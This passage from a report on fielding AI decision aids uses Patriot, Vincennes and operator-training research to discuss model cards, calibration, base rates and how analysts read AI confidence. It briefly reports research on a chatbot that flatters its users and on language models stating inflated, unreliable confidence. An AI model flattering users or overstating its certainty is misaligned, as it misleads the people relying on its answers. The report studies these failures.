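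The officials also knew that a Patriot could not track a Scud once the range gate had shifted by 50%. At 20% every eight hours, the gate would shift that far in about 20 hours. The GAO found that nobody in the office used the Israeli data to work this out. On 21 February the office sent users a message warning that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that new software was on its way. The message gave no number of hours. Officials told the auditors that they had assumed no crew would run a battery long enough to lose a target, so they saw no need for more detail.

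By the time of the attack, the battery at the air base had been running for more than 100 hours, so it had last been started on 21 February or earlier. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and would have set the clock back to zero. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

In the missing entry, the condition would be eight hours since the last restart. The sign would probably be "none", since the GAO mentions nothing on the screen that would have alerted the crew. The action would be to restart the system after making sure that another battery is watching for missiles. Without the eight-hour figure, a conscientious crew could have read the message, restarted once a day, and still been unable to track a Scud for the last four hours of each day. The crew might not have followed a better instruction, but doing so would have taken less than five minutes a day.

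### Ding's explanation

Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that accidents like this one begin years earlier, in how armed forces buy software. Under the usual "waterfall" model, officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and its future operators comment only near the end, when big changes cost too much. In the Dhahran case, he writes, technical specialists knew about the fault and had a patch. They gave it low priority because they assumed operators would not run the computer for so long. He blames a "considerable disconnect" between the Army's users and its software contractors (Raytheon designed the software), and he thinks a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented the accident.

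The GAO's account supports part of this. The Patriot's designers expected it to face Soviet aircraft in Europe and to move after a few hours in one place, whereas the batteries in Saudi Arabia mostly stayed put. But in February 1991, officials in the Army's own project office assumed that runs would be short. The auditors also attribute the software's late arrival to the difficulty of arranging wartime transport, not to low priority. The office could have produced a better warning, without any change at Raytheon, by either telephoning one battery to ask how long it had been running or dividing 50 by 2.5. Dhahran is therefore weak evidence for Ding's claim about contractors, but good evidence that the people who maintain a system may not know how others use it.

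Ding's article uses Dhahran only as an illustration, and the Patriot's record in 2003 supports his argument better. Tests had already shown that the system could mistake aircraft for missiles that home in on radar, but nobody had corrected the fault or included it in operator training. Ding recommends involving operators from the start. He contrasts these failures with flight-planning software that the US Air Force's own developers built with constant comments from users. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, a surge of flights caused outages, and the team made several fixes within 12 hours. Ding admits that this evidence comes from one mission.

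Operators can usefully comment on a handover document even when it is too late to change the software. For example, someone who worked shifts on a Patriot battery would probably have asked how many hours counted as "very long".

### Model cards and system cards

AI developers already publish documents that resemble a handover document. The model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, briefly describes a trained model's intended use, performance for different groups and known limitations. According to the review in *Knowledge Cards* (2026), similar formats followed for datasets, as did system cards, which extend the idea to the risks of deployment. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) uses standard headings that include the model's developer, version, training, licence and contact address, its intended uses and users, and its performance measures.

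Recent cards describe the model better than they describe its limits. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needed. Only about 60% covered unsuitable uses, and about 20% covered how to interpret the model's workings. An earlier analysis of 32,111 cards, *What's documented in AI?* (2024), also found them unevenly informative. Both samples consist mostly of what developers chose to upload, so they may not resemble the documents that come with a military contract.

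ARI wants Congress to require a stricter card for military AI. The contractor would have to list gaps in the training data, the conditions in which it validated the system, the conditions in which it expects performance to get worse, the failures seen in testing, and the missions the system should not be used for. This would give the headquarters most of what it needs from the developer. But ARI intends the same card for programme managers, operators and Congress, and a page that helps Congress with funding the truck detector will not help an analyst decide whether to believe a box.

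Even a good model card cannot describe a system that the model's developer has never seen. The language model that writes the daily summary of truck boxes might come with a card covering its test scores and its tendency to invent facts. The card could not mention that the summary omits the northern sector when the photographs fail to load, because that fault comes from how the integrator connected the model to the archive. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure, which a language model presents as current and a technician then follows, although no single component appears to have failed. They argue that a claim of reliability needs test results for the exact configuration in use, including its prompts, tools and data sources.

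System cards should fill this gap, but *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) finds that most concentrate on the underlying model and omit the other components and their controls, such as login permissions, activity logs and software updates. The integrator therefore has to document the missing parts and test the assembled system, even when the developer supplies a system card.

### Completeness and length

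Every accident seems to justify another entry, but each addition makes the document longer and less likely to be read. There is some evidence from outside the military that people skip instructions. Blackler, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Life is too short to RTFM*, gave questionnaires to 170 people over seven years and followed 15 others through diaries and interviews. Most did not read the manuals for their household and personal products, and younger and more educated people were less likely to do so. Unlike a manufacturer with its customers, an army can order its analysts to read a document, but it can't ensure that they remember a particular entry six months later.

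One person interviewed for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) said that some people read all the documentation at the start and others read it only when they run into trouble. The second group can miss silent failures, because an analyst who sees output that looks normal has no reason to look anything up. Entries about silent failures therefore have to reach analysts before the failures occur.

Shorter documents are easier to use. In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), compliance experts gave a short card on the risks and benefits of an AI use 69 points for usability and a full report 58. Developers gave them 67 and 59. However, some participants found the card too simple for complex decisions. Short documents can also be misunderstood. People interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) liked colour-coded labels for AI models, but many of their comments showed confusion about the ratings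 for accuracy and robustness.

A short warning may also change what people think of a system without changing what they do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that tended to flatter its users, with 2,610 participants. Labels that mentioned this tendency slightly lowered trust in the system, by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, but had limited effect on how far its advice swayed people. The labels described a general fault and did not tell people what to do in a particular case. This is a reason to prefer entries that state a condition and an action, although the experiment did not test any.

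The closest thing to a handover page for operators comes from medicine. The "Model Facts" label, designed by Sendak and colleagues, puts a model's uses, directions, warnings and local performance on one page for the clinicians who act on its output. Their example, for a model that predicts sepsis, warns clinicians not to use the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in an intensive care unit without further evaluation. A hospital that adopts the model needs a new label with its own results. Duke University's innovation institute, where the label originated, makes such labels for its own models, according to *Accelerating health system innovation*. The format is sensible, but Sendak and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it still needed rigorous testing.

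The headquarters could keep two documents in the same way. The full one would hold every test result, for the integrator and for whoever investigates a failure. The analysts' page would hold the nine entries, with only the failure patterns common or serious enough to change what the analysts do. A rare failure that could lead to a strike on the wrong building belongs on that page ahead of a frequent one that wastes ten minutes. Where possible, the integrator should build an entry into the software instead of leaving it on the page. For example, a Patriot display that counted the hours since the last restart and turned red after eight would not have relied on anyone remembering a message.

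## Reading an output: scores, labels and generated text

The truck detector attaches a confidence score to every box. The score runs from 0% to 100% and is higher when the object looks more like the trucks in the training photographs. The map display shows the label "truck" if the score is above the integrator's 60% threshold and nothing if it is below. An analyst who sees only the label can't tell a 61% box from a 99% box. Even if the display showed the score, she would need to know how often boxes with that score turn out to be trucks.

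### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Of all the boxes scored at about 75%, roughly three-quarters should surround trucks. Testers check this by sorting boxes into bins by score, then comparing the average score in each bin with the share of boxes that were right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, define as:

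ECE = Σ (n / N) × |average score − share right|

Here N is the total number of boxes, n is the number in one bin, and the sum runs over all the bins. The result is the average gap between score and accuracy, with fuller bins counting for more. For the detector's 200 boxes, 180 of them right, the calculation might look like this:

| Score | Boxes | Average score | Boxes that were right | Share right | Gap (points) | Contribution to ECE |
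|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70% | 20 | 65% | 10 | 50% | 15 | 1.5 |
| 70–80% | 20 | 75% | 18 | 90% | 15 | 1.5 |
| 80–90% | 40 | 85% | 38 | 95% | 10 | 2.0 |
| 90–100% | 120 | 95% | 114 | 95% | 0 | 0.0 |
| Total | 200 | | 180 | 90% | | 5.0 |

The analyst most needs to know how often boxes are right at each score, which the ECE doesn't show, even when it is as low as 5 percentage points. Boxes scored near 65% are right half the time and those near 75% are right nine times in ten, although the two scores look similar on a screen. The ECE also counts overconfidence and underconfidence the same way, so it doesn't show that the bottom bin is overconfident and the bin above it is underconfident. The table would be more useful to her. For comparison, the Air Force's experimental targeting program had a gap of about 65 points between confidence and accuracy.

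The table also shows that raising the threshold from 60% to 70% would remove 10 of the day's 20 false boxes but hide 10 real trucks.

Calibration alone does not make a score useful. A detector that gave every box 90% would be perfectly calibrated here, since 180 of 200 boxes are right, but its scores would not help anyone find the 20 false ones. AUC, which Sendak and colleagues criticised as a guide for clinicians, measures how well the scores rank right boxes above false ones. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The detector in the table has an AUC of about 0.74 if boxes in the same bin count as ties.

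### How common the target is

Suppose the headquarters buys another detector, which divides photographs into squares and raises an alert for each square that seems to contain a truck. Its sensitivity is 95%, so it flags 95 of every 100 squares that contain a truck. Its false-alarm rate is 2%, so it also flags 2 of every 100 squares that don't. The table applies these rates to 100,000 squares in two places.

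| | Army depot: 1 square in 10 has a truck | Farmland: 1 square in 1,000 has a truck |
|---|---|---|
| Squares with a truck | 10,000 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 9,500 | 95 |
| Missed squares | 500 | 5 |
| Squares without a truck | 90,000 | 99,900 |
| False alerts | 1,800 | 1,998 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 84% | 4.5% |

The detector works equally well in both places, but farmland has so few trucks that false alerts far outnumber correct ones. If p is the share of squares that contain a truck, the share of alerts that are correct is 0.95p / (0.95p + 0.02(1 − p)).

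An analyst who moves from the depot to the farmland will see alerts go from mostly right to mostly wrong, even though the detector has not malfunctioned. She may well report a malfunction, and even without one the detector may be useless to her. For half of the farmland alerts to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%. She can trust a square without an alert more on the farmland than at the depot, because the detector misses only 5 trucks among about 98,000 unflagged squares on the farmland, compared with 500 among about 89,000 at the depot.

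The same change distorts confidence scores. Suppose the developer calibrated the detector at the depot, where it gives a square a score of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1 that the square contains a truck. Before anyone looked at the image, the odds were 1 to 9, so the evidence in the image multiplied them by 81. In farmland the starting odds are 1 to 999. If trucks and empty ground look the same in both places, the same evidence raises those odds to 81 to 999, so the square should score 7.5% rather than 90%.

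Operators therefore need to know how common targets were in testing and how common they are in the field. The developer can supply the test figure, which belongs beside the error rates in the handover document. Nobody knows the field figure exactly, but the headquarters can estimate it from past reports, and even a rough estimate will distinguish 1 in 10 from 1 in 1,000. Targets can be even rarer than that. Brookings reports that in the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war there were nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot crews might have had to counter, and 41,000 aircraft sorties. With those numbers, only about 1 in 100 alerts from the detector above would be right.

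### The USS Vincennes

A correct output can also mislead the person reading it. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its Aegis combat system had accurate data showing that the aircraft was climbing, as an airliner would. The crew reported that it was descending, like an attacking fighter. According to *Machine Failing*, the decision to fire came about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar.

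The Navy and Congress mainly blamed the crew, who they said had expected an Iranian attack and, under stress, ignored or misread evidence that didn't fit. Investigators called this "scenario fulfillment". The men in the ship's combat information centre also had little experience of using Aegis under pressure. A Newsweek investigation reported that one tactical officer was uncomfortable with computers and used his screen as a place to stick notes.

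Ding traces the error to the design of the display. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, argued for an indicator showing how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. He lost the argument, so controllers had to compare altitudes from different times and work out the change in their heads, on paper or with a calculator. Jaffe recalled that the Navy discussed the requirements document in one meeting of a few hours. Later tests were unlikely to expose the problem, because crews could often guess the direction and timing of the mock attacks.

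The two accounts are compatible, and both accept that the data on the airliner were right. A crew that expects an attack is more likely to conclude that a plane is descending if it has to work out the direction itself. The official report doesn't settle the question of design, since it refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

It is less clear whether Jaffe's indicator would have saved the airliner. If the crew misread falling range as falling altitude, they might have noticed their mistake on seeing the word "climbing" on the screen. But if the reassigned track number had led them to data on a Navy aircraft, the indicator would have correctly shown that aircraft descending, and they would still have been looking at the wrong aircraft.

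The truck display could apply Jaffe's idea to the age of its photographs by showing "31 days old" instead of a capture date, so the analyst doesn't have to calculate the age herself.

### Confidence in generated text

The language model that writes the daily summary produces fluent text without showing a confidence score, although it internally calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as a confidence score, but in a paragraph the probabilities depend on wording as well as truth. "No movement" and "nothing moved" mean the same thing and split the probability between them, so a low probability for either phrase may be a poor guide to whether the trucks moved.

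An operator can also ask the model how confident it is. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested how well the replies indicate whether an answer is correct. Four models answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence. In a separate step, each model chose whether to show its answer to a user or reply "I don't know". The numerical ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the models' internal probabilities.

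The stated ratings better predicted whether the model would later keep its answer. Kumaran found the same pattern in four "reasoning" models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. Google's Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 on more than 98% of the questions in a hard test on which the first four models each got fewer than half right.

A model's stated confidence can also be inconsistent. If a question has four options and only one is right, its confidence in the four should add up to 100%. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), the average totals ranged from roughly 135% to 243% when the researchers presented the answers as the user's, and from 198% to 315% when they presented them as the model's own. An analyst who asks a chatbot how confident it is in its summary is therefore likely to get an inflated figure. Larger models may help a little.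 *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) found them better calibrated overall, but still overconfident on questions without answer options.

Hedges such as "I think" are not much better. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) prompted three models from 2024 to express certainty or doubt in their answers. Across five languages, 15% of GPT-4o's most strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 39% and 49% for the two Llama models. The Llama models were about equally accurate whether their wording was strong or weak. Wording also varied with the language. Most of GPT-4o's Japanese answers contained weak expressions, while 80% of its Mandarin answers contained strong ones.

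Without such prompting, models' answers rarely include expressions of doubt, and readers take a plain statement as a confident one. Training may be part of the cause. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident-sounding ones, whether or not they are correct.

### What users believe

Steyvers and colleagues measured the gap between what models get right and what users believe models get right. In their first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, with the model's explanation, and estimated the probability that each was correct. Their estimates distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, against 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities. The internal probabilities therefore contained information about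 likely errors that the text did not convey to readers.

The models in that study are now old, and most participants lacked expertise in the subjects of the questions. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment with everyday questions. The researchers showed each of 5,151 American adults who use AI one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. The wrong medical answer gave the starting dose of a blood-pressure drug as 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct dose.

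On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 on average and wrong answers at 3.63. If the ratings follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen rating of a correct answer would be higher than one of a wrong answer only about 55% of the time. The participants could not look anything up and had nothing at stake, so the experiment shows how little people can tell from the text alone and doesn't measure how well they would do at work.

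In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people with higher trust in a chatbot did worse when it was wrong but better when it was right. People more familiar with the topic were also less accurate when the chatbot was wrong, apparently because they misjudged what they knew. If the same is true of intelligence analysts, a general feeling of knowing the area may make them overconfident in a bad summary, though specific local knowledge could still help them spot an error.

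### Whether explanations expose errors

One response is to have the system explain itself, for example by highlighting the part of an image that led to a box or by generating a paragraph of reasons. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice, sometimes even when they could have found out that it was wrong.

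Newer evidence suggests that adding explanations to AI advice improves people's performance only slightly on average. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments with 7,706 participants that compared AI advice with and without explanations. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. However, explanations could help when the advice is right and hurt when it is wrong, and an average across all decisions would hide this. Operators looking for failures care most about the wrong advice.

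Results in medicine are just as mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies of how explanations affected performance, of which five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a presentation on nuclear safety reviews, Stein (2026) says that clinicians using biased AI with explanations were still 9.1 percentage points less accurate than without AI. He does not name the study, so the figure needs checking before anyone relies on it.

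The fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues directly examined wrong advice. Each of 208 people judged eight claims with an AI verdict and a certainty score, and chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the system's uncertainty, and a control group saw neither. Everyone could open two documents with the evidence.

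| Group | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| No explanation | 73% | 36% | 83% |

The differences in how participants used the verdict were not statistically significant. Participants found the explanations helpful, and those who had them were less likely to open all the evidence. Skipping some of the evidence saves time when an explanation is accurate, but it would be dangerous if the explanation omitted something. Some participants said the explanations helped them find mistakes in the system's reasoning, which they could do because they had the documents to check the explanations against. The experiment can't show how explanations would work without that evidence.

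When Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the models' answers, longer answers made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For the truck summary, a line reading "0 of 40 northern photographs loaded" would be more useful than a paragraph on why the north is quiet, provided the number comes from the archive and not from the language model.

### Comparing displays

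An integrator who wants to show uncertainty has several options, and experiments have tested some of them better than others.

| Display | Example | What happened in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Score | "85% confident" | Warren and colleagues' fact-checkers used 63% of verdicts with certainty above 50%, and 47% of those below |
| Verbal label | "I am not sure" | Steyvers and colleagues found that wording matched to a model's internal confidence improved people's estimates of its accuracy, but not their own answers |
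| Range | "60–85% likely" | None of the experiments described here tested one |
| Abstention | "I don't know" | Kumaran's first four models abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points; no users took part |
| Links to sources | A web link below the answer | In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10–28% of people clicked |
| Evidence in the same window | A document that opens beside the answer | 64% of the fact-checkers opened both documents for every claim |

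People respond to scores and labels, which helps only if the labels are accurate. In the chatbot experiment, Warren and colleagues attached high- and low-confidence indicators to both right and wrong answers. Among participants who saw an indicator, high confidence raised the accuracy rating from 3.62 to 3.77, the same increase as when the answer was correct. An integrator who adds a badly calibrated label could therefore mislead operators as much as the text informs them. The label can also reduce trust later, because participants lost more trust in a wrong answer if it had come with high confidence.

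Users can interpret the word "confidence" in different ways. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight young chatbot users. Some took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that an answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate or that matched its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer. The sample is too small to show how common each interpretation is. A display can avoid the ambiguity by stating what was measured, such as "In testing, 10 of 20 boxes with this score were trucks."

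That wording also shows how little evidence the number is based on. With only 20 boxes, the true share could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%. Showing a range would make this explicit, though somebody should test whether tired analysts read it correctly or just look at the top figure.

Some displays only make people more cautious. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more correct ones.

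Evidence that opens beside the answer seems the most promising aid for generated text, because operators can use it to check a claim instead of guessing from the tone. Links may also reassure people who never open them. In the chatbot experiment, source icons led to more trust than percentages did, although participants saw them only in a screenshot. Participants in the fact-checking experiment often opened the documents, but they had up to five minutes per claim, and the researchers had told them that the evidence was reasonably reliable. Operators in a busy headquarters may open documents less often.

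Abstention is useful only if the operator can see it. The truck display already abstains when it hides a low-scoring box, but nothing on the screen shows this. A grey outline marked "possible truck, not confirmed" would show the analyst where to look. For the daily summary, a few lines of ordinary code could count the photographs that loaded and, if there were none from the north, replace the paragraph about the north with "No photographs received". The integrator would then not have to rely on the language model to report that something is missing.

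## Training operators to expect particular failures

The six analysts learn from the handover page that the detector mistakes shipping containers for trucks. An analyst can know this and still report a container as a truck at the end of a night shift, because she may not recognise that the photograph shows one of these cases. Training lets her practise recognising them. The evidence on how to train people for this comes from small experiments with AI models and from investigations of accidents involving automated weapons.

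### Choosing which failures to teach

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-stage method. Trainers sort test cases by whether the model was right, then describe groups of cases on which it often errs. They turn each description into a guideline, such as "do not use the model for linear equations in one variable", and have users practise applying it. Finally, they measure whether the teaching worked.

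A model may err in hundreds of ways, and people can remember only a few. Two numbers help trainers choose:

coverage = errors in the group / all errors

error ratio = wrong cases in the group / right cases in the group

Suppose the integrator has test results for 1,000 of the detector's boxes, of which 100 are false.

| Group | Boxes | False | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
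| Near container yards | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| Near any building | 600 | 70 | 530 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Beside grain silos | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.0 |
| All boxes | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

Container yards are worth teaching because they account for 30% of the errors and half of the boxes there are false. Buildings account for more of the errors, but about 12% of the boxes near them are false, compared with 10% overall, so an analyst who checked those boxes would find errors only slightly more often than if she checked boxes at random. Silos have the highest error rate, but it is based on only four boxes, so the pattern may be chance, and remembering it would prevent few errors.

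Stringham and colleagues counted a group as worth teaching if the model was wrong at least one time in three, an error ratio of 0.5. They would accept a lower ratio where errors are more serious, as in medical diagnosis. The ratio doesn't measure how much harm an error does, so the headquarters has to consider that separately.

Some models have more teachable failures than others. Stringham and colleagues examined 4,900 school mathematics problems, grouped by the skill each requires. For GPT-3.5-turbo, five groups passed the threshold and together covered 37.6% of its errors. For the newer GPT-4o, only one group did, and it covered 11.2%. Someone using GPT-4o would have only one pattern to remember, but nearly nine in ten of its errors would fall outside it. Both models are now old, and two are too few to establish a trend. But if better models make more scattered errors, teaching patterns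 will prevent a smaller share of them.

Software can help describe the groups, with uneven results. Stringham and colleagues tested four automated methods on known failures and scored the descriptions from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). When GPT-4o was given all the errors and asked what they had in common, its descriptions often scored between 3.5 and 4, and reached about 4.5 on one set of mathematics questions. Those from a more elaborate method, introduced in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023), never scored above 3.25. One of them described errors in abstract algebra as "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which leaves users to decide what counts as complex. A better description mentioned field extensions, eigenvectors and cyclic groups.

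### Practice compared with being told

Mozannar and colleagues tested all four stages on people. In one task, participants decided whether blurred road photographs contained traffic lights, with advice from an image detector that was right 79% of the time. All of them first read a card, similar to a model card, that gave the detector's accuracy overall and in certain conditions, such as 90% for images with more than five traffic lights and 62% for images with one to four.

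Some participants then took a series of lessons. In each, they judged a photograph while seeing the detector's answer, and learned whether they and the detector had been right. They then read a description of the wider group the photograph came from, saw how well people and the detector did on that group, and could browse more examples. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

| What participants had besides the card | Accuracy with the detector's help |
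|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.2% |
| Practice with feedback, but no descriptions | 80.4% |
| Full lessons | 82.6% |
| Full lessons and on-screen recommendations | 79.9% |
| On-screen recommendations only | 81.4% |

Only the full lessons produced a statistically significant improvement over the card alone, a gain of 5.4 percentage points. Since everyone had read the card, this suggests that practice can help beyond reading alone. The recommendations about whether to use the detector's answer did not add to the benefit of the lessons.

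It is less clear which part of the lessons helped. The group that practised without descriptions scored only 2.2 points lower, which could be chance, and its examples also came from a different method of finding failures. Mozannar and colleagues report an earlier experiment in which participants had to work out the patterns from examples. Only half described them accurately, and those who did performed significantly better. This is a reason to give analysts both the container photographs and the sentence explaining what they have in common.

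The second task was a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with answers and one-sentence explanations from GPT-3.5-turbo. The lessons made no difference on this task, where participants scored 75.0% without them and 74.4% with them.

Several things could explain this. People working alone got only 52.8% of the questions right, so a participant who correctly distrusted the model might still not have known the answer. Mozannar and colleagues also point out that some of the model's explanations contained expressions of doubt, from which participants may already have learned what the lessons would have taught them. Stringham and colleagues suspect that the descriptions were too imprecise and that accuracy on the questions was the wrong measure.

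### Learning to predict when a model will fail

Stringham and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a different measure. They asked 20 participants whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, without asking them to answer the questions. Participants then learned the descriptions from the 2023 experiment, practised with feedback, and judged the same 20 questions again. Predictions improved for 18 of the 20. The average improvement was 0.88 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which is large by the usual convention.

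The improvement varied greatly by subject, and on some subjects participants got worse.

| Subject | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The descriptions mentioned global facts, elementary mathematics and sociology, but none of the three subjects in the lower half of the table. Participants had learned that the model did well on sociology, and they seem to have put moral questions in the same category. Before the lessons, they predicted that the model would fail on 16 of the moral questions they saw, and afterwards on only 3. An analyst who was taught that the detector was reliable at army depots could make the same mistake by assuming it was also reliable at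 the scrapyard next door.

The overall gain is also open to doubt. The researchers trusted few of the answers from a pilot with online workers, so they recruited doctoral students in language processing and their friends instead. Participants answered the same questions before and after the lessons, and no comparison group answered them twice without the lessons. The model, GPT-3.5-turbo, dates from 2022 to 2023.

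Part of the gain may also come from how the researchers scored the answers. Some questions matched none of the descriptions, and participants got these right by recognising that no description applied. Nobody could have done this before reading the descriptions, and the share of correct answers on these questions rose from 0% to 63%. If 5 of the 20 questions were of this kind, as the paper's account of the design implies, those questions alone would have raised the average score by about 16 percentage points. The total average gain was 20 points for participants without graduate training in computer science and 11 for those with it. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that people can learn where a guideline stops applying than that they can predict failures in general.

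The measure is useful, but it covers only part of the analyst's job. She may correctly predict that the detector will fail on snow and still be unable to find white trucks in a snowy field herself. The headquarters should test both skills, because more training on the detector will not help an analyst who is out of practice at reading photographs by hand.

### A practice set for the truck detector

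An integrator training the analysts could borrow from both experiments. Half of the boxes near container yards are right, so the practice set needs real trucks from those yards as well as containers. If every practice box from a yard were false, the analysts would learn to reject every box near a yard, and would have lost 30 real trucks in the 1,000 test boxes.

The set should also include places that look like container yards but on which the detector does well, so that the analysts learn when the pattern doesn't apply. Some photographs should fit no guideline, and analysts should be allowed to answer "no guideline applies". After each judgement, the analyst should learn whether the box was right and then read the description.

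The final test should use photographs the operator has not seen before. It should count separately the false boxes she caught and the true ones she rejected, so that rejecting more boxes overall is not mistaken for skill at spotting errors.

### A general course for AI users

Some courses teach people about AI in general instead of one system's failures. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (Bogart, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Carnegie Mellon University developed for a US Navy programme in operating and maintaining robots. Its six "AI user" modules covered subjects such as data quality, typical sources of error, and how to identify and troubleshoot a failing system. In each module, trainees took a short quiz, worked through tasks in a simulated environment, applied what they had learned to a naval problem, and then took the same quiz again.

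Two groups of 13 took the course as part of six weeks of robotics training, though eight people in the first group came from community colleges rather than the Navy. Quiz scores improved significantly, but scores on broader tests of AI literacy did not. Neither result is conclusive, because the trainees had already seen the quiz questions, which would make an improvement more likely, and a test on so few people can easily miss a moderate effect.

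Bogart and colleagues mostly blame the literacy tests. One question was which of four fields is a subfield of AI, which a robot operator doesn't need to know. They prefer questions about situations at work. In their example, a model predicts landing-gear failures, and the maintenance reports used to check it contain vague entries such as "mechanical issue". The trainee has to recognise that inconsistent labels may prevent the model from learning useful patterns.

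Scores on these scenario questions correlated at 0.70 with scores on a written reflection about an AI task, and at 0.61 with performance in choosing and labelling images to train a detector. These figures come from only ten people. The trainees took the scenario test only after the course, so the results can't be used to tell whether the course improved their judgement. Five intelligence specialists who had not taken the course competed against the trainees, but Bogart and colleagues left the full results for another publication.

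The developers had written two more modules, on language technologies and on decision support and uncertainty, but left them out as less relevant to robotics. The truck analysts would need both. Even the complete course would not cover containers, and the general curriculum that NSPM-11 ordered for American national security staff will probably have the same limitation. General training could help an analyst understand why a detector tested on dry ground might fail on snow, but she would still need the detector developer's test results to know that hers was tested on dry ground.

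### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. Patriots in the same deployment also appear to have destroyed nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the most detailed account of the crews' training. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot from the late 1970s and led the US Army's internal work on operator vigilance after the shootdowns.

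The Patriot can engage a target in semi-automatic mode, where an operator must authorise the engagement it recommends, or in automatic mode, where it fires unless an operator stops it. The logic for the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard would have operated in a nuclear war, when accepting a high risk of error made sense. The Patriot works lower in the atmosphere, among friendly aircraft, where mistaken identity is much more likely. When the Army introduced the Patriot in the 1980s, its guidance was not to use automatic mode.

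In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used automatic mode against Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to work through every step of an engagement. Hawley reports that after the war the Army came to trust the mode too much, and then reduced the training and experience of its crews. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about the risks of relying on automation in air defence, but he says he could not persuade the people who designed the system and its training.

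On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado after classifying the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. Brookings reports that the signal meant to identify the jet as friendly failed, either in the aircraft's transponder or the battery's receiver. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio through another battery and had a limited picture of the airspace.

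Two days later, the pilot of an American F-16 received a warning that a radar had targeted him. He assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired at it, but it belonged to a Patriot battery, according to The Register (2004). That article also quotes a CBS report in which operators saw false targets on their screens and wondered whether they were real.

The second shootdown, of a US Navy F/A-18 in April, came after radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile and a tactical director ordered the launchers brought from standby to ready. According to Hawley, the interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found the jet instead. The jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

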